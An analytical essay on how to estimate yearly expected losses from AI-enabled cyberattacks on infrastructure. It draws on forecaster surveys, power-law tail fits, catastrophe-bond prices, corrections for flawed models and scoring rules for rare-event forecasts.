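We can get a rough idea of where each group sees the danger by multiplying its median answers for the baseline.

| Attackers | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
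| Individual hackers | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack in the year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

The historical rate of 13% lies between the researchers' figure and those of the two groups they surveyed. The expert column comes from only four people. The two groups differ in their totals and also in where they think most of the danger comes from, with the experts pointing to leading states and the superforecasters to criminal groups and mid-ranking states. Leading states can already build such worms, so AI would add little to their abilities. If the experts are right, this AI capability would therefore barely change most of the baseline risk.

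The model also assumes that all members of a class are equally capable. The median superforecaster gave a 7% chance that an individual professional hacker could do everything a worm requires except build the hardest component. Under the model's assumption, this means that most likely none of these hackers could. But suppose it means that 7% of them could. The respondents estimated that there are at least 10,000 such hackers, so 2,500 would get the hardest component in the AI condition. About 175 of those could do the rest, and only one would have to be willing. This simplification may partly explain the model's low uplift.

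### What respondents said about the damage

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. With the AI capability, the median expert put it at 41%, about 3.5 times the implied baseline of about 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times a baseline of about 5%.

Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline answers into expected losses by assuming that such an attack would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. They report losses of $2.4 billion a year based on the experts' answers (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year based on the superforecasters' answers ($110 million to $7.8 billion). These figures are medians of the simulated results, but an expected loss is a mean. Judging by the intervals, both sets of results look roughly lognormal. If they are,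 the means are about $3.9 billion for experts and $2.3 billion for superforecasters.

Respondents then divided the year's total damage into bins. These are the median baseline answers for two of them:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $100 million–$1 billion | 20% | 35% |
| Probability of $1–10 trillion | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| Larger bin's contribution, as a multiple of the smaller bin's | 47 | 29 |
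| Tail exponent implied by the two bins | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The experts judged the larger bin to be about 210 times less likely than the smaller one, but its losses are 10,000 times larger, so it adds about 47 times as much to the expected loss. The two bins are four tenfold steps apart, so the experts' probability falls by a factor of about 3.8 per step, which gives the exponent of 0.58. The largest losses dominate the total when the exponent is below 1, and both exponents are well below that.

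The exponents describe only the two ends of the range. If the experts' probabilities fell steadily from 20% to 0.095%, the three bins above $10 billion would add up to 1.8%, but the median expert gave 12% when asked directly about a single attack that large. The middle bins must hold much more probability than a steady decline would give them, unless the medians for the two questions come from people with very different views.

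Respondents then confirmed or adjusted the expected losses computed from their bins. The medians of the confirmed totals were:

| | Baseline | With the AI capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

### Is a baseline of $10–15 billion plausible?

Halstead and Righetti don't believe the baseline totals, which are at least ten times the historical average. Worms spread exponentially, so the researchers expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and the historical average already includes the largest ones. Many small worms could in principle explain the difference, but this reasoning makes that unlikely. The researchers put more weight on their other estimates.

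This argument counts against small worms as an explanation, but it also makes the record weaker evidence. If the largest attacks cause most of the damage, 17 years is too short to be sure of seeing one. For example, if the chance of a worm that costs more than $100 billion is 2% each year, the chance of seeing none in 17 years is about 71%.

The respondents' estimates of how often large attacks happen are roughly in line with the historical record, and nearly all of the gap in expected losses comes from how large they expect the worst attacks to be. One worm in 17 years, NotPetya, has cost about $10 billion, a rate of about 6% a year. The median superforecaster's estimate is 5%, and the median expert's is 12%. If nearly all the expected loss comes from attacks of at least $10 billion, the experts' $15 billion implies an average cost of about $125 billion per attack, and the superforecasters'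 $10 billion implies about $200 billion. These averages are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, but both are far above the cost of NotPetya.

The researchers' own upper limit is a better reason to doubt the totals. If no worm could cost much more than $150 billion, an average of $125 billion to $200 billion is not credible. Lloyd's scenarios support this limit. They imply a cost of about $2,600 per infected computer, so a loss of $1 trillion would require about 385 million infected computers, which is five times as many as in Lloyd's worst scenario and almost a fifth of all the computers in the world. Respondents who gave such losses a 0.1% probability may have been thinking of something like a worm that also stopped payments or hospitals for weeks, but we can't tell from the medians.

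The form may also have raised the answers, because people tend to lean towards giving each bin an equal share. If there were seven bins and respondents put a weight of just 1% on equal shares, this would add 0.14 percentage points to the top bin, more than the median expert's whole answer. The superforecasters' 0.1% is also a round number that people might choose for anything very unlikely. Respondents could correct their totals, but someone who has never thought about the average yearly damage from worms has little reason to reject the figure on the screen.

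The baseline could reasonably be higher than the historical average, because it includes the AI of 2025, which attackers did not have for most of the period since 2009, and because companies have become more dependent on computers. But defences have improved too, so these changes can't easily explain a tenfold increase. The respondents probably set their totals too high, mainly by giving too much weight to losses above a few hundred billion dollars.

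The ratios are more believable than the totals, since both ways of asking gave roughly a three- to fivefold increase. A bias towards equal shares would still distort the ratios, because it adds about the same amount to each total. If it added $5 billion to each of the experts' medians, the corrected totals would be $10 billion and $62 billion, and AI would multiply the expected loss by about six instead of 4.5.

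### How AI overtook the survey's assumptions

Respondents did not expect the AI condition to be met soon. The study's summary gives median dates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030. When they answered, the best models were already good at finding software flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks.

In early 2026 Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.6 model on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, did so 181 times. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems, and later publicly released a version with strong safeguards.

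Halstead and Righetti do not think this meets their condition, because nobody had released a version without safeguards. Anthropic's results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, while the condition is about moderately skilled people working alone. But they cannot rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it, and they write that the respondents' dates "now appear conservative".

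The baseline, in which AI stops improving in 2025, therefore no longer describes the real world. The totals for the AI condition don't fully describe it either, because they assume anyone can download the models. An analyst who wants a figure for the AI of late 2026 might look between the two, but the survey doesn't indicate where.

The same models can help defenders find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for the first weeks or months after a release, because users take time to install fixes even if AI can write them quickly. They consider the longer-term effect uncertain. When survey respondents estimate one total for the year, their answers combine the dangerous months with the safer ones that may follow.

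### Deaths or dollars

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and the public about major AI risks in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 35% for the median member of the public.

Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The yearly risk is quite steady, at roughly 3% to 4%, which is perhaps surprising given how much AI may improve over the period.

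These answers don't give an expected loss in dollars, because an event can qualify through deaths alone. At 4% a year, events that barely qualify would add $20 million a year to expected losses if they all qualified through 50 deaths, valued at $10 million each, but $4 billion a year if they all qualified through $100 billion in damage. The forecast also covers accidents, so only part of the 4% concerns attacks.

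LEAP did ask one question entirely in dollars, about the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031. If it progresses rapidly, the median is $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. The two medians differ by $24 billion a year, which is about the same as the increase that the superforecasters' medians imply for worms.

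The distributions behind the two estimates have very different shapes. For cybercrime, a lognormal curve through the $70 billion median and the $93 billion figure has a mean only about 9% above the median. Cybercrime losses come from many separate frauds, so no single event can change the total much, and it makes little difference whether a survey reports the mean or the median. For worms, most of the expected loss can come from a year with a 1% chance of happening.

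LEAP's AI conditions are also much broader than the one in Halstead and Righetti's worm study. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 is 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. The difference reflects the combined effect of every change that comes with rapid progress, including better defences. The worm study's condition is more useful for decisions about a single capability, but LEAP's conditions are probably closer to how AI will develop.

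### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland obtained much higher probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts in late 2025 about harm from 24 AI risks over the next five years. Each expert distributed 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published probabilities are averages, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*.

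The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments take no further precautions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports an average of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. Cyberattacks were in the same category as the development of weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that category was also among the top five, and its chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% even if companies and governments took practical precautions. Because the category combines cyberattacks with weapons development, we can't tell how much of the probability comes from cyberattacks, let alone from attacks on infrastructure.

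The scale makes the dollar losses even harder to recover. These are the top three levels for two of the ten types of harm:

| Level | Infrastructure damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Widespread regional disruption or failure of critical services | $1–100 million |
| Severe | Regional to national collapse | $100 million–$10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

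A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit in any level. A week-long blackout that affects 100 million Americans and costs $100 billion is severe by its effect on infrastructure but catastrophic by its cost. Experts were told to use the highest level that applied, so it would count as catastrophic. A million deaths, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state would also count as catastrophic, whatever the financial loss.

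Even if every catastrophe were financial, the range of possible losses would be too wide for an estimate. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. That adds $2 billion a year to the expected loss if the catastrophe costs $100 billion, and $200 billion a year if it costs $10 trillion.

The probabilities may be too high if experts leaned toward splitting them equally among the five levels, which would give each level 20%. The average for the most worrying risk was 21.5%. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance, but moves a third of the way toward an equal split, would report 10%. Because the study reports averages, a minority of very worried experts could also account for much of the result.

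The study's results are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The risks overlap, since one attack could involve both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the combined figure should be lower. But LEAP's experts implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI-driven event that passes their threshold, which requires far fewer deaths than a catastrophe in the study. Part of the gap comes from harms that LEAP did not count, such as lost privacy, and from damage that builds up over several years. How the questions divided up the possibilities may well explain some of the rest.

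### Forecasts about infrastructure

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) attracted 67 forecasters between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026. The question covered critical infrastructure in the 19 G20 countries, and the answer was no.

The question could have resolved yes with very little damage. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as significant, and the attack did not have to cause physical damage. But somebody also had to attribute the attack to a state, and there had to be credible reports that AI played a substantial part. The question's conditions excluded several of the best-known recent attacks. The attempt on Poland's energy plants could not have counted because Poland was not on the organisers' list of eligible countries. The attackers of the Mexican water utility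 used AI but never got into its control systems. The British power plant shut down in July, after the question had closed.

The forecasters gave their final probability of 4% just before the question closed, when almost no time remained for a new attack. It therefore mostly measured the chance that a qualifying attack had already happened or was about to come to light, so doubling it to get a yearly rate would be wrong. A forecast from December would be much more useful for estimating the risk.

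On the forecasting website Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country by the end of 2024. The 84 forecasters who answered gave this about a 1% chance, and no such disaster occurred. This one outcome is little evidence of the forecasters' accuracy, since a probability of 0.1% or 5% would also have looked reasonable afterwards.

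This question at least uses a threshold in dollars alone, so we can combine it with an assumption about larger losses. Suppose losses above $1 billion follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6, close to the values from the worm survey, up to a cap of $1 trillion. The average loss is then about $23 billion, and a 1% chance over the question's 19 months gives an expected loss of roughly $140 million a year. With a cap of $10 trillion, the expected loss rises to about $360 million a year. But an exponent for data loss may be quite wrong for physical damage, and the forecast predates the recent advances in AI.

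Metaculus also has two questions about disasters that AI malfunctions might cause before 2032. Forecasters there give an 80% chance of at least 100 deaths and/or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion. These answers can't show how quickly the probability of either kind of loss falls, because the death threshold rises tenfold between the questions while the damage threshold rises 200-fold. If we treat disasters as independent events, the two chances correspond to an average of 1.6 and 0.5 disasters over the period. The tail exponent is then about 0.5 if the forecasters were thinking of deaths and 0.2 if they were thinking of dollars.

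Official warnings usually contain even less of the information needed to estimate losses. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the country would likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, Burrows reported. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" normally means a probability of about 55% to 75%. If the agency used the word in that sense, its estimate is far above the other forecasts about infrastructure. But it did not say how much damage an attack would have to do to count, so an attack that briefly closed one small plant presumably would.

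The headline of the agency's own news release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), is more definite and describes the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. Either version is consistent with the 1% forecast on Metaculus, because the British warning covers attacks of any size, while the Metaculus question covers only those costing more than $1 billion. Neither forecast shows how quickly the probability falls as attacks get larger.

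LEAP's organisers could fill much of this gap by asking the same panel about cyberattacks on infrastructure separately from accidents, using several loss thresholds measured only in dollars. The answers for the largest losses would still be hard to trust, but other analysts could see how much of the expected loss depended on them.

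## Checking a tail estimate against outside evidence

Suppose a panel puts the chance of a $1 trillion attack on infrastructure at 0.1% a year. No attack has come close to that size. We can use that record to rule out large probabilities, but it barely helps us choose between small ones.

To find the highest probability that a quiet record leaves open, we look for the yearly chance p at which 20 quiet years would be a 5% fluke:

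(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14%.

The record therefore rules out only yearly chances above about 14%, at 95% confidence. A 14% chance would add $140 billion a year to the expected loss, while the panel's 0.1% adds $1 billion. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of quiet years, so confirming that the yearly chance is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 quiet years.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead of a limit, but the guess is unreliable here. The rule divides the number of events plus one by the number of years plus two, so no events in 20 years gives 1/22, or 4.5% a year. It assumes at the start that every probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Before any data are included, that assumption implies a 50% chance of a trillion-dollar attack next year, which is unreasonable, and twenty years of data are too few to correct it.

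Adding more countries does not help much either. Twenty countries that each go 20 years without such an attack make 400 country-years, which lowers the upper limit on the chance of an attack to about 0.75% a year per country. But the chance that at least one of the 20 suffers such an attack could still be as high as 14% a year. Countries also use much of the same software, so their records are not independent.

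### When attackers change

Even the 14% limit assumes that the yearly chance was constant for 20 years. If new AI models changed what attackers could do a year ago, we have only one year of relevant data, and a single quiet year is compatible with any chance up to 95%. The analyst can keep the older years by assuming, for example, that AI has at most tripled the risk, which gives a limit of 42%. But the factor of three is a judgment, probably made by the same sort of people who answered the survey.

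The attackers in the record may also have had different aims from those who would cause a catastrophe. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about finance. Most known attackers want money, and costs lead them to targets at the edge of the system. Attackers who want disruption would attack the core. If they have a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year, the worst 0.1% of outcomes consist entirely of their attacks. A record of every theft would not help to estimate the damage from those attacks, so the record is biased however long it is.

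This follows from the assumption that profit-seekers never cause a catastrophe, but that assumption is less reliable for infrastructure. For instance, the criminals whose attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline wanted a ransom. The argument still fits the power grid quite well, because the states most able to attack it mostly refrain from doing so outside active conflict.

### Fitting a curve to recorded losses

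Statisticians can fit a curve to the thousands of records of smaller cyber losses and extend it to losses larger than any recorded. The resulting estimate depends mostly on the tail exponent.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal data were lost in an incident, and it was the same across types and sizes of organisation. At that exponent, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total loss by about 2.7, because a longer record tends to include larger incidents. However, the number of people affected by a data breach is a poor guide to financial losses and a worse one to blackouts.

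Two later papers by largely the same researchers use dollar losses collected by the data company Advisen. Advisen recorded more than 132,000 incidents between 2008 and 2020, but only 3,792 of them, fewer than 3%, included both a loss and the company details the researchers needed. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used these incidents to estimate exponents that were typically below 0.5, which implies an infinite mean. Only six of the losses involved industrial controls. The researchers also acknowledge that estimates from past losses are backward-looking.

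Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, are more doubtful about these data. Recorded losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and companies may never pay them in full, yet a few such records can determine the exponent. Leaving out the largest losses did not solve this problem, because the exponent and the insurance premiums calculated from it then varied with how many losses the researchers left out.

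Their results for utilities suggest a further problem, which is that many small losses can determine the fit. The data contain 45 losses, from $30 to about $10 million, and six estimation methods give exponents between 0.10 and 0.19. A power law starting at $30 with the standard estimate of 0.13 would put 18% of losses, or eight of the 45, above $10 million, but only one was that large. It would also put 7% of all utility incidents above $10 billion, which is absurd. The exponent describes how widely small losses vary and is useless for estimating catastrophic ones. Some of the other very low exponents in the Advisen studies may have the same cause.

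Some studies find an infinite mean, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) describes a tail with a finite mean and infinite variance, which corresponds to an exponent between 1 and 2. An infinite-mean model can also fit data on a quantity whose true mean must be finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* mentions such fits for deaths in earthquakes and pandemics, which cannot exceed the world's population.

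*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for catastrophes. It used a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, such as one faulty software update. It found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Claims do not show an event's full economic cost, so the study measured size by the number of insured victims. A power law with an exponent of 0.74 was plausible, which would make an event ten times larger about 5.5 times rarer. But the data could not rule out a lognormal curve, which would make the largest events much rarer than the power law predicts.

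Henderson and colleagues value the largest event in their data, the MOVEit data breach, at $2 billion. They estimate that an event 100 times larger, costing $200 billion, happens every 206 years on average. When they refitted the curve to resampled data, the standard deviation of that return period was 621 years.

The average return period also makes the risk look smaller than it is, because an expected loss depends on the average yearly chance. If half the fits gave a return period of 50 years and half gave 362, the average would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be 1.1%, or once in 88 years.

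The curve does not match older history very well. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years includes nine events that large since 1998. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004 and that victim counts track costs only loosely. The risk may have fallen since the early worms, or 2020 to 2024 may have been a lucky period, and five years of claims are too few to show which.

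### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

Averaging past losses would usually give too low a figure, even if the analyst knew the exponent. Suppose cyber catastrophes cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion and follow a power law with an exponent of 0.74, so that their true mean is about $14 billion. In a sample of 24, as many as on Johansmeyer's list, there is an even chance that no loss exceeds $95 billion. Samples without a loss that large average less than $7 billion. The other half of samples average about $22 billion, because some contain a loss of several hundred billion dollars.

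The estimate is therefore correct when averaged over all possible samples, but the analyst has only one sample. More than half of the true mean comes from losses above $95 billion, and her sample may contain none of them. Adding data from the same few years helps little if most of the added losses are small.

### Using smaller attacks to check a larger one

We can also use a tail exponent to check the panel's 0.1% against past attacks. Among the best-known attacks that caused physical disruption, only the one on Jaguar Land Rover has a published cost above $100 million. Most costs are unpublished, so we assume that two attacks in 20 years, or 0.1 a year, cost more than $100 million. A $1 trillion loss is 10,000 times larger, or four tenfold steps.

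| Exponent | Where it comes from | Implied yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Upper end of the typical range in Malavasi and colleagues | 0.1% |
| 0.58 | Experts' answers in the worm survey | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | Maillart and Sornette | 0.016% |
| 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues | 0.011% |
| 1 | Boundary between finite and infinite means | 0.001% |

The panel's estimate is about nine times the 0.011% implied by an exponent of 0.74. That gap is a good reason to ask the panel how an attack could become so large, but not to replace their answer. Nobody has shown that one power law holds from $100 million to $1 trillion. An attack that brings down a whole grid might need different attackers and tools from one that stops a car factory, and the size of the economy limits the largest losses. The exponents also come mostly from data on information theft and losses at insured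 companies. If two exponents both seem reasonable, the analyst should report the results from both, since they can easily differ by a factor of ten.

### What insurance prices imply

Investors in a cyber catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money if an insurer's losses from a single cyber event pass a set amount. In return, the insurer pays them a yearly rate called the spread. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms of a three-layer, $300 million bond that covers the insurer Beazley from 2026 to 2028.

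| Beazley's loss from one event | Modelled yearly chance of reaching the layer | Investors' expected loss | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500–600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| $600 million–$1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| $1–1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

Only the spread is a market price. The probabilities are another model's output, from the modelling firm RMS, although investors have put money at risk after seeing them.

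If investors only wanted to break even, the 7% spread would imply that they expect to lose the whole top layer about once in 14 years. In RMS's model, losses reach that layer about once in 102 years. The truth could be between the two or outside them, but investors surely want a profit, so 7% is a reasonable rough upper limit on what they expect to lose.

Most of the gap between the spread and the expected loss is probably a risk premium. In *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, a summary for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, Pain (2024) reports that investors want a higher return because the product is unfamiliar and hard to resell, and because they worry that a major cyberattack would also lower the prices of their other investments. The premium can change quickly. Artemis calculates that spreads on Beazley's bonds averaged 10.7 times the expected loss in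 the 2024 deals and 6.8 times in the latest one. The spread fell even though the modelled expected loss rose slightly, from 1.15% to 1.39%, so anyone who read the spread as a probability would have wrongly concluded that the risk had fallen.

The modelled probabilities also imply a tail exponent of about 1.25, since they fall from 2.33% at $500 million to 0.98% at $1 billion. With this exponent, two $100 million attacks in 20 years would imply only a one in a million yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack. But Beazley's policies cap payouts, so the tail of its losses is thinner than that of the economy's losses.

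The bonds leave out most of the infrastructure losses we want to estimate. Pain notes that policies exclude some losses from war and critical infrastructure, in wording that varies between policies. A state's attack on the grid could therefore be the costliest cyberattack in history and still cost bondholders little. The bonds also leave out uninsured losses. If Beazley bore a tenth of insured losses, and insurers bore a tenth of all losses, a $1 billion loss to Beazley would imply total losses of $100 billion. These shares are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the attack.

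Investors in the top layer also lose no more once Beazley's loss passes $1.4 billion, so they would demand the same spread whether the worst attack could cost Beazley $2 billion or $20 billion, if both were equally likely. The market is also small. Tradable cyber bonds totaled $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best, reported by Artemis.

Reinsurers, which insure insurers, take on larger sums. Pain estimates that insurers pass on about half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, compared with 10–15% in older lines such as property. This suggests that insurers fear a single event hitting many customers, but it doesn't show how likely they think such an event is. Pain also cites a forecast by the modelling firm CyberCube that, as the market grows, insurers will need $121 billion of capital to manage a 1-in-250-year loss on US cyber policies. This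 forecast gives a probability of 0.4% a year for a very large loss, but it too comes from a model and covers only insured losses.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

Suppose a model of the power grid gives a $1 trillion attack a yearly chance of one in a million. That figure is correct only if the model's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

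P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is one in a million a year, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1% a year. The case where the model is sound contributes 0.999 in a million to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million a year, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

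A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

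"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds: the underlying theory may be false, the model may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. In a 1954 nuclear test, the designers understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Long arguments are especially vulnerable to mistakes. One estimate of the danger from a particle collider, below two in a billion a year, took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in it after the collider had been running for five years.

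The correction matters less for higher estimates. If the panel's estimate of 0.1% has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 2%, the corrected estimate is only 0.12%. The same assumptions would triple an estimate of 0.01%, to about 0.03%.

The correction also mostly pushes estimates up. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 0.1% is flawed, the corrected estimate is 0.09% if the true risk in that case is zero, but 0.59% if it is 5%. Ord and colleagues accept this asymmetry because they are considering extremely low estimates, where almost any other value would be higher. Surveys are a harder case because narrow bins and rounding may already have pushed the estimate up.

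### Can the same correction inflate any risk?

Critics object that this kind of reasoning could make anything look dangerous. Whatever the model's estimate, someone can suggest that the risk is 1% if the model is wrong, and a large enough loss in that case will then dominate the expected loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues for taking small risks of enormous harm seriously. It considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, a big enough claimed disaster could justify banning almost anything. It replies that people who warn about AI do not give tiny probabilities. That may be a fair defence of a 0.1% estimate, since people routinely insure against risks of that size, but it does not support acting on an estimate of one in a million.

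In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) makes a related criticism of arguments about the far future. He objects to giving a surprising claim a 1% chance without evidence and then relying on the size of the stakes to make the expected value large. There are countless such claims, and many contradict one another, so most must have very low probabilities. Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the writers he criticises, replied that his 1% only illustrated how expected value works.

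Ord and colleagues answer that most trivial actions have no plausible way of causing a disaster. Dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two imagined risks cancel out. An attack on the grid could plausibly cause enormous damage, which is a reason to consider the correction but not to adopt any particular figure.

In the grid example, the result depends heavily on the 1%. Replacing it with one in 10,000 lowers the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Anyone who uses the correction should therefore name a possible flaw and estimate the risk if it is real. For example, the model might treat regional grids as independent when they share control software. An engineer can check whether they do, and the answer may change both the estimated chance of a flaw and the estimated risk if there is one.

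A second, independent argument can also reduce the correction. If two models each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, the correction adds 1 in 100 million to the original estimate. Two surveys of the same experts would not have this effect, because one shared mistake could make both wrong.

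### Scoring forecasts of rare events

We could also ask whether the panelists are good forecasters. The Brier score, a forecast's squared error, works well for ordinary questions, but it barely differs between a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and one who gives it 0.01%.

| Outcome | Score for 0.1% | Score for 0.01% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000099 |
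| Catastrophe | 0.9980 | 0.9998 | 0.0018 |

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the second forecaster does very slightly better in every year without a catastrophe. If the true chance is 0.1%, the first does better on average, but only by 0.00000081 per question. On an ordinary question, such as one about an election, someone who says 50% when the true chance is 60% scores 0.01 worse on average than someone who says 60%. That gap is over 12,000 times as large, so one such error could outweigh a tenfold error on thousands of questions about catastrophes.

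We would need about 20,000 independent questions to detect the tenfold error reliably, with an expected gap of twice its standard error. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster much more for giving a very low probability to something that then happens, we would still need about 11,000. No scoring rule can do much better, because the two forecasters disagree about something that happens at most once in a thousand questions.

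So organisers have to rely on scores for more common events and hope that the skill carries over, but there is little evidence that it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which looks back at its 2022 tournament, found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. We therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether the probability of extinction is high or low by siding with whoever scored better on short-run questions, though the result doesn't show that good forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes.

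Simple algorithms also did well in the tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen can keep an excellent record until the first catastrophe. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This supports using medians for ordinary questions, but it is little help in judging whether a median probability of 0.1% for a trillion-dollar loss is too high or too low.

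Researchers can test forecasts of moderately rare events if they are willing to wait. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions from Philip Tetlock's project on expert political judgment, asked in 1988 and 1997, about changes in national borders and in which countries are nuclear powers. Such changes are uncommon but have known causes, so forecasters have a fair chance of predicting them. Some of the questions could not be resolved until 2022.

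For attacks on infrastructure, organisers could get useful scores sooner by asking the same panel about losses of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend testing a risk estimate against the smaller, more common disasters it predicts. Suppose a panel expects one $100 million attack a year, but only two occur in ten years. If the panel's rate were correct, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 0.3%. The organisers would have good evidence that the panel overestimates how often attacks of that size occur, and a reason to ask whether it makes the same mistake for $1 trillion attacks.

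## Reporting the estimate and deciding with it

An expected loss of $5 billion a year could come from a 50% chance of a $10 billion attack or from a 0.1% chance of a $5 trillion one. Readers can't tell which from the expected loss alone, so a report needs to show how the analyst arrived at it.

### What to publish besides the mean

The next two tables show the core of such a report, using an invented panel of five experts. The experts estimate yearly losses from attacks on US infrastructure, first without a new AI capability and then with it. The first table averages their probabilities, uses the log-uniform mean as the loss for each bin, and counts losses below $1 billion as zero.

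| Loss in the year | Chance of at least the lower figure, baseline | Same chance with AI | Contribution to expected loss, baseline | Contribution with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | 4% | 10% | $117 million | $313 million |
| $10–100 billion | 1% | 2% | $313 million | $625 million |
| $100 billion–$1 trillion | 0.2% | 0.4% | $664 million | $1.25 billion |
| $1–10 trillion | 0.03% | 0.08% | $1.17 billion | $3.13 billion |
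| Total | | | $2.27 billion | $5.32 billion |

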